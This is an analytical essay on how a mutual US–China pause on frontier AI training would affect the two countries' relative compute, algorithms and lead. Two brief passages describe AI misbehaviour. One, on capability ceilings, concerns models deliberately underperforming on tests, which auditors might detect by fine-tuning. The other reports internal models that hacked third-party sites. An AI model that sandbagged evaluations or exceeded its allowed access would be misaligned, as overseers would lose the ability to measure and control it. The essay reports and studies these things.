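# How a Mutual Pause on AI Training Would Shift the US–China Balance

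## What a training pause would stop, and where the two countries stand

A mutual training pause is an agreement under which the United States and China both stop training AI models more capable than those they already have. The two countries build nearly all of the world's strongest models, and people who propose a pause mostly want time to learn how to control such systems before more powerful ones arrive. During a pause, companies would still sell their existing models, factories would still make chips, and researchers would still develop new ideas. The gap between the two countries could therefore grow or shrink even while neither trained more capable models. How much it changed would depend on exactly what the two sides agreed to stop and how far apart they were when the pause began.

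### How developers make a frontier model

A language model is a mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next word fragment in an enormous body of text, measures the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. After weeks or months of this on tens of thousands of chips, the model has broad knowledge but no particular tendency to do what a user asks.

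In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug or solving a mathematics problem. A grader (a program, a person or another model) scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. This stage has mattered much more since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before they answer. The research institute Epoch AI found that the best scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, have since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without such reasoning.

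Inference means running a finished model for users. It uses the same kind of chip as training, but it doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model doesn't improve.

A pause would halt the pretraining of stronger models and further reinforcement learning on existing ones, while inference would continue. The two overlap, because reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. The model generates many attempts to be scored, and only the parameter update that follows is training in the strict sense. A company could generate and store the attempts during a pause and do the updates afterwards. Whether a pause also covered the small experimental runs that developers use to test ideas before a large run would depend on its wording.

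### Three forms of pause

The simplest pause would ban all training above some trivial size. This rule is easy to state, and an inspector would only have to establish whether a cluster is training at all. But it would also stop the training of small specialized models and any safety research that needs its own training runs.

A ceiling lets both sides train up to a fixed level, and its effect on the balance depends mostly on where that level is set. If it is set at the best American model, American companies must stop at once while Chinese companies may continue until they reach it, so the gap in models closes even if everyone complies. If it is set at the best Chinese model, both sides stop and the United States keeps the stronger models it already has. A ceiling on the number of operations (FLOP) used in training is comparatively easy to define, but as algorithms improve, the same amount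 of computing produces better models. A ceiling on capability avoids that problem but requires a trustworthy measurement. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests a combined index such as Epoch AI's, with some private tests added. Companies might make their models underperform on purpose, but the group thinks auditors could probably catch this by briefly training the model on the tested tasks to see how well it can do them.

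The same group describes the third form, a rule that all compute must serve outside customers. Any chip that is not answering a paying user's request has to sit idle, so no compute is left for training, but companies keep their revenue. The loopholes involve data. A company could stockpile training data before the rule began, have an outside firm generate and grade AI attempts at tasks and then buy them back, or save logs of its own customer traffic to train on later. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customer traffic, and would place auditors inside the companies with the same access as a senior employee. Even so, people would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

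A training pause is harder to carry out between two countries than within one. Without preparation, the group expects, each country might have to shut down the large majority of its AI chips for a while, because neither could verify that the other was using its chips only for inference. With preparation, engineers could modify the hardware so that it can only do inference. The group's preferred sequence moves from a full stop to a slowdown in which 70% of compute serves customers, 25% goes to safety research whose code and results companies must publish, and the remaining 5% may go to improving models. The trailing country could keep making progress during the slowdown.

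### Effective compute

Whichever form the two governments chose, what each side could train on the day the pause ended would depend on its effective compute, E:

E = C × A

C is training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. A is algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Epoch AI's data illustrate how much A can change. OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023 and which scores 126 on Epoch's index. Moonshot, a Beijing company, used about 4.2 × 10²⁴, a fifth as many, to train Kimi K2 Thinking, which it released in November 2025 and which scores 145. Efficiency had risen at least fivefold in under three years, although some of the gain may have come from training on the outputs of stronger models (distillation), which the formula includes in A.

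Training compute is in turn the chip stock, K, times the share of it that goes to training, s, over some fixed stretch of time:

C = K × s

Divide the American figure by the Chinese one and the relative position of the two countries falls into three parts:

ratio of E = ratio of K × ratio of s × ratio of A

During a total halt, s is zero on both sides and the ratio is undefined, so the two countries have to be compared when training resumes. The ratio may have changed by then even if both keep the agreement. Suppose, as an invented example, that the United States starts with ten times as many chips as China, and that the two countries use the same share for training and have equally good algorithms. The ratio is then 10. If the American stock doubles during the pause and the Chinese stock triples, the ratio will be 6.7 when training resumes at equal shares. If China instead devotes twice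 as large a share of its chips to training as the United States does, the ratio will be 3.3. If American researchers have also gained a 50 percent lead in algorithmic efficiency during the pause, it will be 5.

The identity is a simplification, in some places a severe one. It treats the three parts as independent when they are not. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American developer of the Claude models, describes algorithmic improvements as "both a function and a multiplier of compute". Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips. A country with a larger K will therefore tend to increase its A faster, unless the pause restricts experiments too.

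American and Chinese chips also differ. Lennart Heim, then at the research organization RAND, estimated in 2025 that matching a cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, along with more electricity and harder engineering (Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*). Comparing clusters only by the number of operations they perform leaves out most of these difficulties.

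Several companies also share the American stock of compute, so none of them can use all of it for a single run, and some are more efficient than others. By Epoch AI's admittedly speculative estimates, xAI put more than seven times as much compute into Grok 4 as OpenAI put into GPT-5, yet GPT-5 scored higher. The identity is useful for tracking which way each change pushes the balance, but not for predicting a model's score.

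### The lead in months

The natural measure for assessing a pause is the lead, the number of months the trailing country needs to match the leading country's current best model. The AI Futures Project, Epoch AI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests models for the US government, all publish estimates. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), calculated the gap for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July on two indexes, one from Epoch and one from Artificial Analysis, a private testing firm.

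| Source | What it compares | Chinese lag, in months |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Overall judgment, August 2026 | 4–8 |
| Epoch AI | Average since 2023, data to December 2025 | 7 (from 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's index, July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index, July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest case, because there are three different estimates of its lag. The model performed about as well as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek, its Chinese developer, chose to report. DeepSeek itself acknowledged a lag of 3 to 6 months in its technical paper, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* points out, and CAISI estimated eight months.

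CAISI uses a statistical method from school examinations. It assumes that each model has a hidden ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and that the chance of a correct answer depends only on θ − δ. CAISI fits this to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks to place all the models on a single scale, then calculates a Chinese model's lag from the date American models passed the same point. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, and some of the tests are not public. The use of private tests seems to matter most. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting a program in another language, they scored 44% and 60%.

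The gap similarly widened when Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October 2026, putting 60% of the weight on private questions or hidden answers and counting practical agent tasks more heavily. The leader's advantage over the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) grew from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46, according to 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. The very short lags measured in the summer were therefore probably due in large part to the old index. scaling01 had already complained that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of that index and that it did not account for how hard each test was. Kimi K3 was at the frontier in one specialty, writing efficient low-level code for AI chips, but in research-level mathematics it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

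The gap is smaller still when measured by popularity. On Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1527 and the top Chinese model, Kimi K3, scored 1488 in the third week of November, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. A 39-point gap means that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. By coincidence, the gap was also 39 points in March. The Next Web (2026), writing about Stanford University's annual AI Index, presented that as a lead of under three percent, but the percentage means little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. The votes reflect taste in everyday conversation, where most strong models are good enough, so they have little bearing on which country could train the more powerful system.

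Lags can be measured backward or forward. Most published lags are backward-looking, meaning they give the time since the leader had what the laggard has now. The lead as defined above is forward-looking. scaling01 extended the trend of Chinese scores on Epoch's index and projected that they would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, in March 2027. That is a lag of 11 months, with a range of roughly 9 to 14. The backward-looking lag from the same trend lines was 6 months. The two measures can differ widely when the leader is speeding up, and the forward-looking one is a forecast, with the usual weaknesses.

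The balance that a pause would freeze also depends heavily on when it begins. Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index just after its release in July but ninth by mid-September, after a round of American releases, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The swings are larger over a longer period. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from a Washington technology-policy group, shows the gap on Epoch's index falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then widening to about 9 by November 2025.

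SCSP also gives later scores of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3. At 14 points a year, that 5-point gap is a little over four months. The conversion is shaky, though, because Epoch AI equates a larger gap with four months. It reports that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by 8 points on average since January 2026, which would be nearly seven months at the older pace of 14 points a year.

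Almost all of these numbers compare released models. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement, and every developer would have unreleased work when a pause began. That is one reason to think the true American lead is toward the upper end of the range. Opinion in the autumn leaned the same way. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a gap of up to nine months. Four to eight months is still a fair summary of the evidence, and the estimates of one or two months deserve little weight.

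### The ratio of compute

The gap in chips is much larger. In late 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put total American compute at ten times China's, and Heim had used the same round figure earlier that year. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, in which the United States adds 31 times as much compute as China during 2026 if nobody smuggles chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continues at its usual rate. If the American stock doubled that year, the overall ratio would rise from 10 to about 15 without smuggling and stay at 10 with it. Large legal sales of American chips to China would lower the ratio.

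Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, which gives ratios of 25 to 1 and 50 to 1. Those ratios cover only the two companies' output, so they leave out Google's and Amazon's own chips and the foreign chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or already own. For access to compute as a whole, the paper gives a US lead of about 11 to 1 if Washington tightens its export controls. Anthropic has an interest in the subject because it competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for those controls, but its figure is close to everyone else's. The best available estimate for 2026 remains about 10 to 1, though it could easily be off by a factor of 1.5 either way.

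Astral Codex Ten estimates that ten times the compute should give a lead of one to two years, but the measured lead is only 4 to 8 months. Heim explains the difference by the share, s, of chips used to train frontier models. Even American companies use only a fraction of their chips for this, so a country with far fewer chips can still train a frontier model if it concentrates them on that task. But it cannot run as many experiments, support as many competing developers or serve as many users. The lead is also shorter because new methods spread quickly from the leader to the laggard. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States alone halted, China would need about a year to catch up, well over the measured lead, because so much Chinese progress draws on American models and algorithms.

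If a tenfold difference in effective compute corresponds even roughly to one to two years, a twofold difference corresponds to about four to seven months, which is about as long as the whole measured lead. Even modest changes in K, s and A during a pause could therefore matter.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked third-party sites. Both stopped training their new models for a time and largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. The same month, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recounts that more than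 1,300 people eventually signed the letter and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The report, itself one of the September calls for a slowdown, urged Washington to raise pacing directly with Beijing at an AI dialogue that the two governments had planned between the Trump–Xi summit in May and Xi's visit to the United States in late September. Chinese state television had said that such talks required the two sides to first separate genuine security threats from mere technological competition, and Xi had said publicly that AI must always remain under human control. On September 8 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was to lead the American delegation, rejected a pause, arguing that China would not join one, which is an objection to a unilateral pause.

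## Research on algorithms while training is stopped

Even if both countries kept to a pause, algorithmic efficiency (the A in the formula for effective compute) would probably continue to rise. Researchers improve it with ideas, data and experiments, and a pause on training would remove only some of these. How much A rises, and whether it rises faster in one country, would depend on how much of this research needs large amounts of compute.

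### What researchers could still do

Theory needs almost no chips, so no form of pause would stop it. The other kinds of work depend on the rule.

| Work | Ban on all but trivial training | Ceiling on training | All compute serves customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training experiments | Tiny ones only | Up to the ceiling | No |
| Generating data with existing models | Yes | Yes | Only before the rule begins |
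| Making inference cheaper | Yes | Yes | Yes, by people |
| Building tools around existing models | Yes | Yes | Yes, with little testing |

The row on experiments matters most. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments. The ratio at Chinese companies appears to be similar. A pause that banned only final training runs would therefore leave most research compute available for experiments, and companies could move the remaining tenth there too.

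A customers-only rule is much stricter. It would stop the experiments, and it would also take away most of the help that researchers now get from AI, because a researcher who asks the company's own model to write code is not an outside customer. (Two companies could presumably sell each other access, unless the rule forbade it.)

### Data made in advance, and cheaper inference

The AI Futures Project thinks the biggest weaknesses of a customers-only rule are two loopholes: companies could generate training data before the rule takes effect, and people could keep making inference more efficient.

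If the two governments announce a pause three months ahead, a company can spend those months collecting graded attempts by its model at programming and mathematics tasks, to train on when the pause ends. These attempts lose some value after the first rounds of updates, because reinforcement learning generally works best on attempts by the model in its current state, and the stored ones come from an outdated version. They remain useful as examples to imitate.

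In the same three months, a country with ten times as many chips can generate about ten times as many attempts from a model of the same size. A stronger model can also solve tasks that a weaker one can't. Generating attempts before the pause therefore favors the United States, and a longer notice period favors it more. The advantage is limited because the thousandth solution to a familiar kind of problem adds much less than the first. During the pause, people in both countries could still write new tasks and graders, which takes very little compute.

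Inference efficiency improves when engineers rewrite low-level code, store a model's parameters with fewer digits, or reuse work the chips have already done. The gains can be large and easy to find. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) report one from building a test of AI systems as researchers. They made a small change so that the AI researcher reused more of the text it had already processed, which cut the cost of running it about fivefold with no difference in measured performance.

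More efficient inference earns a company more revenue per chip during the pause and reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning afterwards. In a hypothetical reinforcement learning run where generating attempts takes 80% of the compute, halving the compute needed for generation would let the same chips do 1.67 times as much reinforcement learning when the pause ends. Some of these gains have a hard limit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that low-level code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve only twofold. China is probably further from this limit and so has more to gain, since the software for Huawei's chips is newer than Nvidia's.

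### How much progress depends on scale

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the best-known estimate of how fast algorithms improve. They analyzed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain over the whole period. They also tested whether newer algorithms helped large models more than small ones, and found almost no difference. If that were right, researchers could find and measure nearly all improvements in small experiments, and a pause on large runs would barely slow algorithmic progress.

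Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by running experiments. They took a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same accuracy. Most individual improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the move to the Transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

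That left much of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained. To explain it, the team trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, from 7.9-fold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolated to the amount of compute used for training in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the total gain is 3,360-fold. The Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and both help more at larger scale.

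The two studies can disagree this much because compute budgets grew about fourfold a year during the same period, so in historical data a gain from better algorithms looks much like a gain from running the same algorithms at larger scale. The experiments avoid this problem, but their largest networks had only 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures rest on a very long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that better tuning of the LSTMs might shrink the gap, and they did not test improvements in data or reinforcement learning. Still, the effect seems unlikely to be negligible.

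If progress depends on scale, researchers could still discover some algorithms during a pause, but they would have to wait until it ended to get most of the benefit. The Transformer, for example, beat the LSTM even in tiny runs, so researchers limited to small experiments could have found it. Other algorithms may look mediocre or even harmful in small runs, and researchers would miss those.

Algorithmic research also yields larger gains for whoever has more compute. By the study's figures, the efficiency of modern Transformers relative to LSTMs rises 63% in a year when compute grows about 4.1-fold, which works out to a factor of roughly 2.2 for every tenfold increase in compute. If someone found an equally scale-dependent algorithm during a pause and both countries adopted it, the United States would gain about twice as much as China if it had ten times the training compute.

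The same research gives a first guess at how much progress would continue during a pause. Cunningham and colleagues report that efficiency grows by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier. On a logarithmic scale, the small-scale rate is 44% of the frontier rate (ln 1.5 / ln 2.5). So if a pause confined researchers to small runs, a little under half of normal pretraining progress might continue. Estimates that also cover later stages of training put normal growth at a factor of 3.5 or even 10 a year, and nobody knows how much of that growth depends on scale.

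### Whether researchers can replace missing chips

Economists treat this as a question about substitution. If compute becomes scarce, can a laboratory keep up its pace by thinking harder about which experiments to run? Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research effort F as a function of research compute K and labor L:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

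Here γ is the weight of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is well above 1, researchers can largely make up for missing compute. When σ is 0, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute and produces nothing without it.

The paper estimates σ, which measures how easily compute and researchers substitute for each other, from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It looks at how far these companies shifted their spending toward compute as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. In the simplest version of the model, σ is 2.58, meaning that the two substitute easily. But progress may depend on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model, and these become more expensive as models grow. With that adjustment, σ is about zero, meaning that extra researchers can hardly make up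 for a lack of compute.

The effect of a pause on research depends heavily on σ. Suppose, for illustration, that compute and labor start with equal weight and a pause cuts experimental compute by 90%. Then 46% of research effort would remain if σ is 2.58, but 10% if σ is zero. If the pause removed all experimental compute, 32% would remain in the first case and none in the second.

The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations from four companies, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. The newer estimate for OpenAI is that it spent nine times as much on experiments as on final training runs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also describes the evidence on compute as mixed, because it is unclear whether experiments must grow along with the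 largest training runs.

During a pause, the largest training runs would stop growing. If the rule allowed experiments up to a ceiling while companies kept installing chips, each company could run more near-frontier experiments per month than before. Under the pessimistic version of the model, this would speed up algorithmic research. A ceiling just below the frontier might therefore hold back AI models but do little to slow the search for better training methods.

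### OpenAI's two slow years

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. The measure is log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, and lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the record for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the losses and found that the trend changed in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

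*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the pseudonymous commenter gw, suggests that OpenAI's recent progress came from resuming larger pretraining runs after failing to scale them up for about two years. On this account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied everything its researchers had learned in the meantime, and used compute already available for a larger run. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. This explanation deserves at least as much weight as the idea that AI has begun to speed up AI research.

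If gw is right, this is the closest thing to a natural experiment on a training pause. OpenAI went two years without successfully scaling up its pretraining, and its researchers still accumulated improvements that produced results within months of each other. But OpenAI kept its experimental compute throughout and made great progress with reinforcement learning, so this resembled a cap on pretraining. The episode offers no evidence about a pause that also stops experiments.

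The sevenfold figure also exaggerates the change in what models can do, since general capability indexes show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use the chance to write longer answers.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the record to propose shared limits based partly on loss, in effect a ceiling. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki hesitated because the numbers show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own curve and a warning that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against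 a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that 22-point gap is about a year and a half of progress. Lorica writes that Anthropic also worries that companies under a pretraining limit would use the time to find better ways to train.

### Help from models that no longer improve

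Researchers would also have the AI models that existed when the pause began. *TasteVal* measures how well such models use a small amount of experimental compute. In each of its eight tasks, such as choosing pretraining data or fine-tuning a model, the AI under test designs experiments and interprets the results. A second AI, the same in every test, writes the code and runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours of computing. Jaffe and Sherburn had 24 experts work under the same conditions, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

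The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each attempt cost about $280 for the model and $9,100 for a human. The computing-time multiplier of the best available model has doubled every three months since December 2025.

That doubling came from new models, so a pause would end it. Researchers could still spend more on existing models. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it became about 1.4 times as efficient but cost 53% more. That gain is equivalent to six weeks of new models at the recent pace, though the uncertainty interval is wide enough to include no gain. A country with plenty of inference compute could buy some of this advantage if the pause let researchers use AI.

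The tasks are easier than real frontier research because they fit on one chip and return a reliable score within minutes. When the researchers withheld the score on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell by half. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature, although the human experts produced none either. Models mostly tuned and combined known methods. If the big gains come from rare changes such as the Transformer, as the scaling experiments suggest, today's models may help less with those changes than the 2.3 implies.

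How much AI speeds up research inside companies is harder to establish. In one METR survey, technical workers put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic reported a gain of roughly 4 times with Mythos Preview. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that the gain at Anthropic is plausibly above 2 times because its staff merge eight times as much code a day as before. The blogger nostalgebraist is more skeptical in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, before coding agents were much use, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Both jumps could simply mark when each company took up large-scale reinforcement learning. METR had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it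 could help other developers.

A pause would break the feedback loop in which better algorithms produce a better model, which then helps find still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on Epoch's index raised research productivity by 15%, and that the actual figure has been around 9% and rising. While training is stopped, better algorithms can't be used to train a better model, so research continues at whatever speed the existing models allow. The country with the stronger models keeps that advantage but stops adding to it.

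### The effect on the ratio

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency normally grows by a factor a per year, and that a fraction f of this growth, on a logarithmic scale, survives the pause. Over T years each side gains a^(fT). If a is the same in both countries, the American-to-Chinese ratio of A changes by:

a^((f_US − f_CN) × T)

If f is the same in both countries, the ratio does not change, no matter how much research continues. If f is 0.5 in the United States and 0.3 in China, and a is 3, American efficiency grows 1.73 times in one year and Chinese efficiency 1.39 times, so the ratio rises by a quarter. An American advantage of 10 to 1 in effective compute becomes 12.5 to 1. With the two values of f reversed, it becomes 8 to 1. The table converts the same difference of 0.2 into months of lead, using the earlier rule of thumb that a factor of two corresponds to four to seven months.

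| Normal growth per year (a) | Length of pause | Change in ratio | Change in lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 year | 1.25 times | 1–2 months |
| 3 | 2 years | 1.55 times | 3–4 months |
| 10 | 1 year | 1.58 times | 3–5 months |
| 10 | 2 years | 2.5 times | 5–9 months |

If the pause permits experiments, the case for an American gain is straightforward. American companies have about ten times as much compute as Chinese companies to run experiments on, and better models to design them. Jaffe and Sherburn tested three Chinese models and counted none as a frontier model at its release.

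The argument that a pause would favor China is that Chinese laboratories have worked for years with far fewer chips, so they should lose less when a pause takes experimental compute away. The substitution model partly supports this. If both countries have equally many researchers, the United States has ten times the compute, σ is 2.58, and China's compute and labor are weighted equally, American research effort is 4.6 times China's. Removing all experimental compute leaves the United States with 7% of its effort and China with 32%, which makes the two countries' remaining efforts equal. In the formula, the United States would have a larger a and a smaller f, and the ratio of A would stay constant instead of growing.

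To pull ahead, China would need more researchers than the US, or researchers who are better at working without compute. There is some evidence that Chinese researchers have this skill in inference efficiency, since writing fast low-level code for chips is the one specialty in which Kimi K3 was at the frontier. There is little evidence of it in other areas. Chinese companies seem to use about as large a share of their research compute for experiments as OpenAI does, and would probably use a smaller share if they had learned to work without experiments.

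A ceiling that does not restrict experiments would therefore probably widen the American advantage in algorithms, by perhaps 10 to 25 percent a year if normal growth is around threefold. A customers-only rule would leave the ratio roughly unchanged, because China's room to improve its inference would offset the larger stock of data that American companies could prepare in advance. Both estimates assume that each country keeps its discoveries to itself, but much of China's progress so far has relied on algorithms that Americans found first.

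## How the trailing side could catch up during a pause

Chinese companies can learn from American ones by reading their papers, hiring their former employees, and training on the outputs of their models (distillation). They could also steal training methods or the weights (parameters) of a finished model. Companies in both countries can learn from open-weight models, though at the moment it is mostly American companies learning from Chinese models. A pause on training would leave all of these routes open, but it would affect how soon the trailing side could use what it learned to build a better model.

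| Route | What the follower gets | What it must still do | When it pays off under a total halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Ideas and some results | Experiments and full training | After the halt |
| Hiring | Knowledge of what worked and what failed | Experiments and full training | After the halt |
| Distillation | Examples of good answers and reasoning | Pretraining, training on the examples, reinforcement learning | After the halt |
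| Theft of methods | Code and training recipes | Full training | After the halt |
| Open-weight models | A finished model | Nothing, unless it wants to improve the model | At once |
| Theft of weights | A finished model | Nothing, unless it wants to improve the model | At once |

### Papers, people and open weights

A new model can help competitors even if its developer publishes almost nothing about it, because it proves that an approach works. DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. In another of the paper's examples, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months.

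Copying doesn't remove the need for research, however, and Chinese companies still use most of their research compute for experiments. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. A total halt would prevent both the experiments and the training run.

Ideas and people also move in both directions. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (Chan, 2026), given to a congressional committee, describes several methods that Chinese companies had published, including a DeepSeek design that reduces the computation and memory a model needs. American companies can use these methods too, and can run more experiments to find out which ones work at scale.

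Open-weight models currently help American companies more than Chinese ones, because the best of them are Chinese. When the American company Thinking Machines built its model Inkling, it did its own pretraining but used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the next stage of training, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

Having the weights also allows a more exact kind of distillation. At each point in a text, the teacher model assigns a probability p(v) to every possible next word fragment v, and the student assigns its own probability q(v). With the teacher's weights, a developer can train the student to minimize

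−Σ p(v) log q(v)

which pushes the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the fragment v* that the model actually produced, and can only minimize −log q(v*). Each fragment of text therefore carries less information about the teacher.

A pause on training would not stop anyone from releasing the weights of an existing model. If an American company released the weights of its best model during a total halt, China would immediately catch up, at least in the models it could run.

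### How distillation works

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appeals to companies short of compute because they pay for an expensive answer once and can use it many times.

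A small model often learns more from a stronger model's reasoning than from its answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this by training a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the outputs of three commercial American models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the small model scored 3% after training on questions and answers alone and 52–55% after training on the American models' reasoning. Examples helped far less when the problems were well beyond the small model's ability. On MATH, a harder set, it scored 11% with answers alone and 12–16% with reasoning.

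The student model also needs to be large enough. Epoch AI compares Qwen models from Alibaba that DeepSeek further trained on R1's outputs. On the GPQA science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, the distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. A country therefore can't use distillation to avoid the cost of pretraining a large model.

Distillation also cannot replace large-scale reinforcement learning, because a model has to learn from its own attempts. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this limits what a follower can copy. Distilled examples mainly help the student model get good enough that some of its attempts succeed and can be rewarded.

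*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, points out that even this start is optional. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, with no examples from a stronger model. The training was less efficient and the model behaved a little oddly, but the method worked.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. A week later, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The White House also alleged that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, which would be another explanation for K3's quality. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

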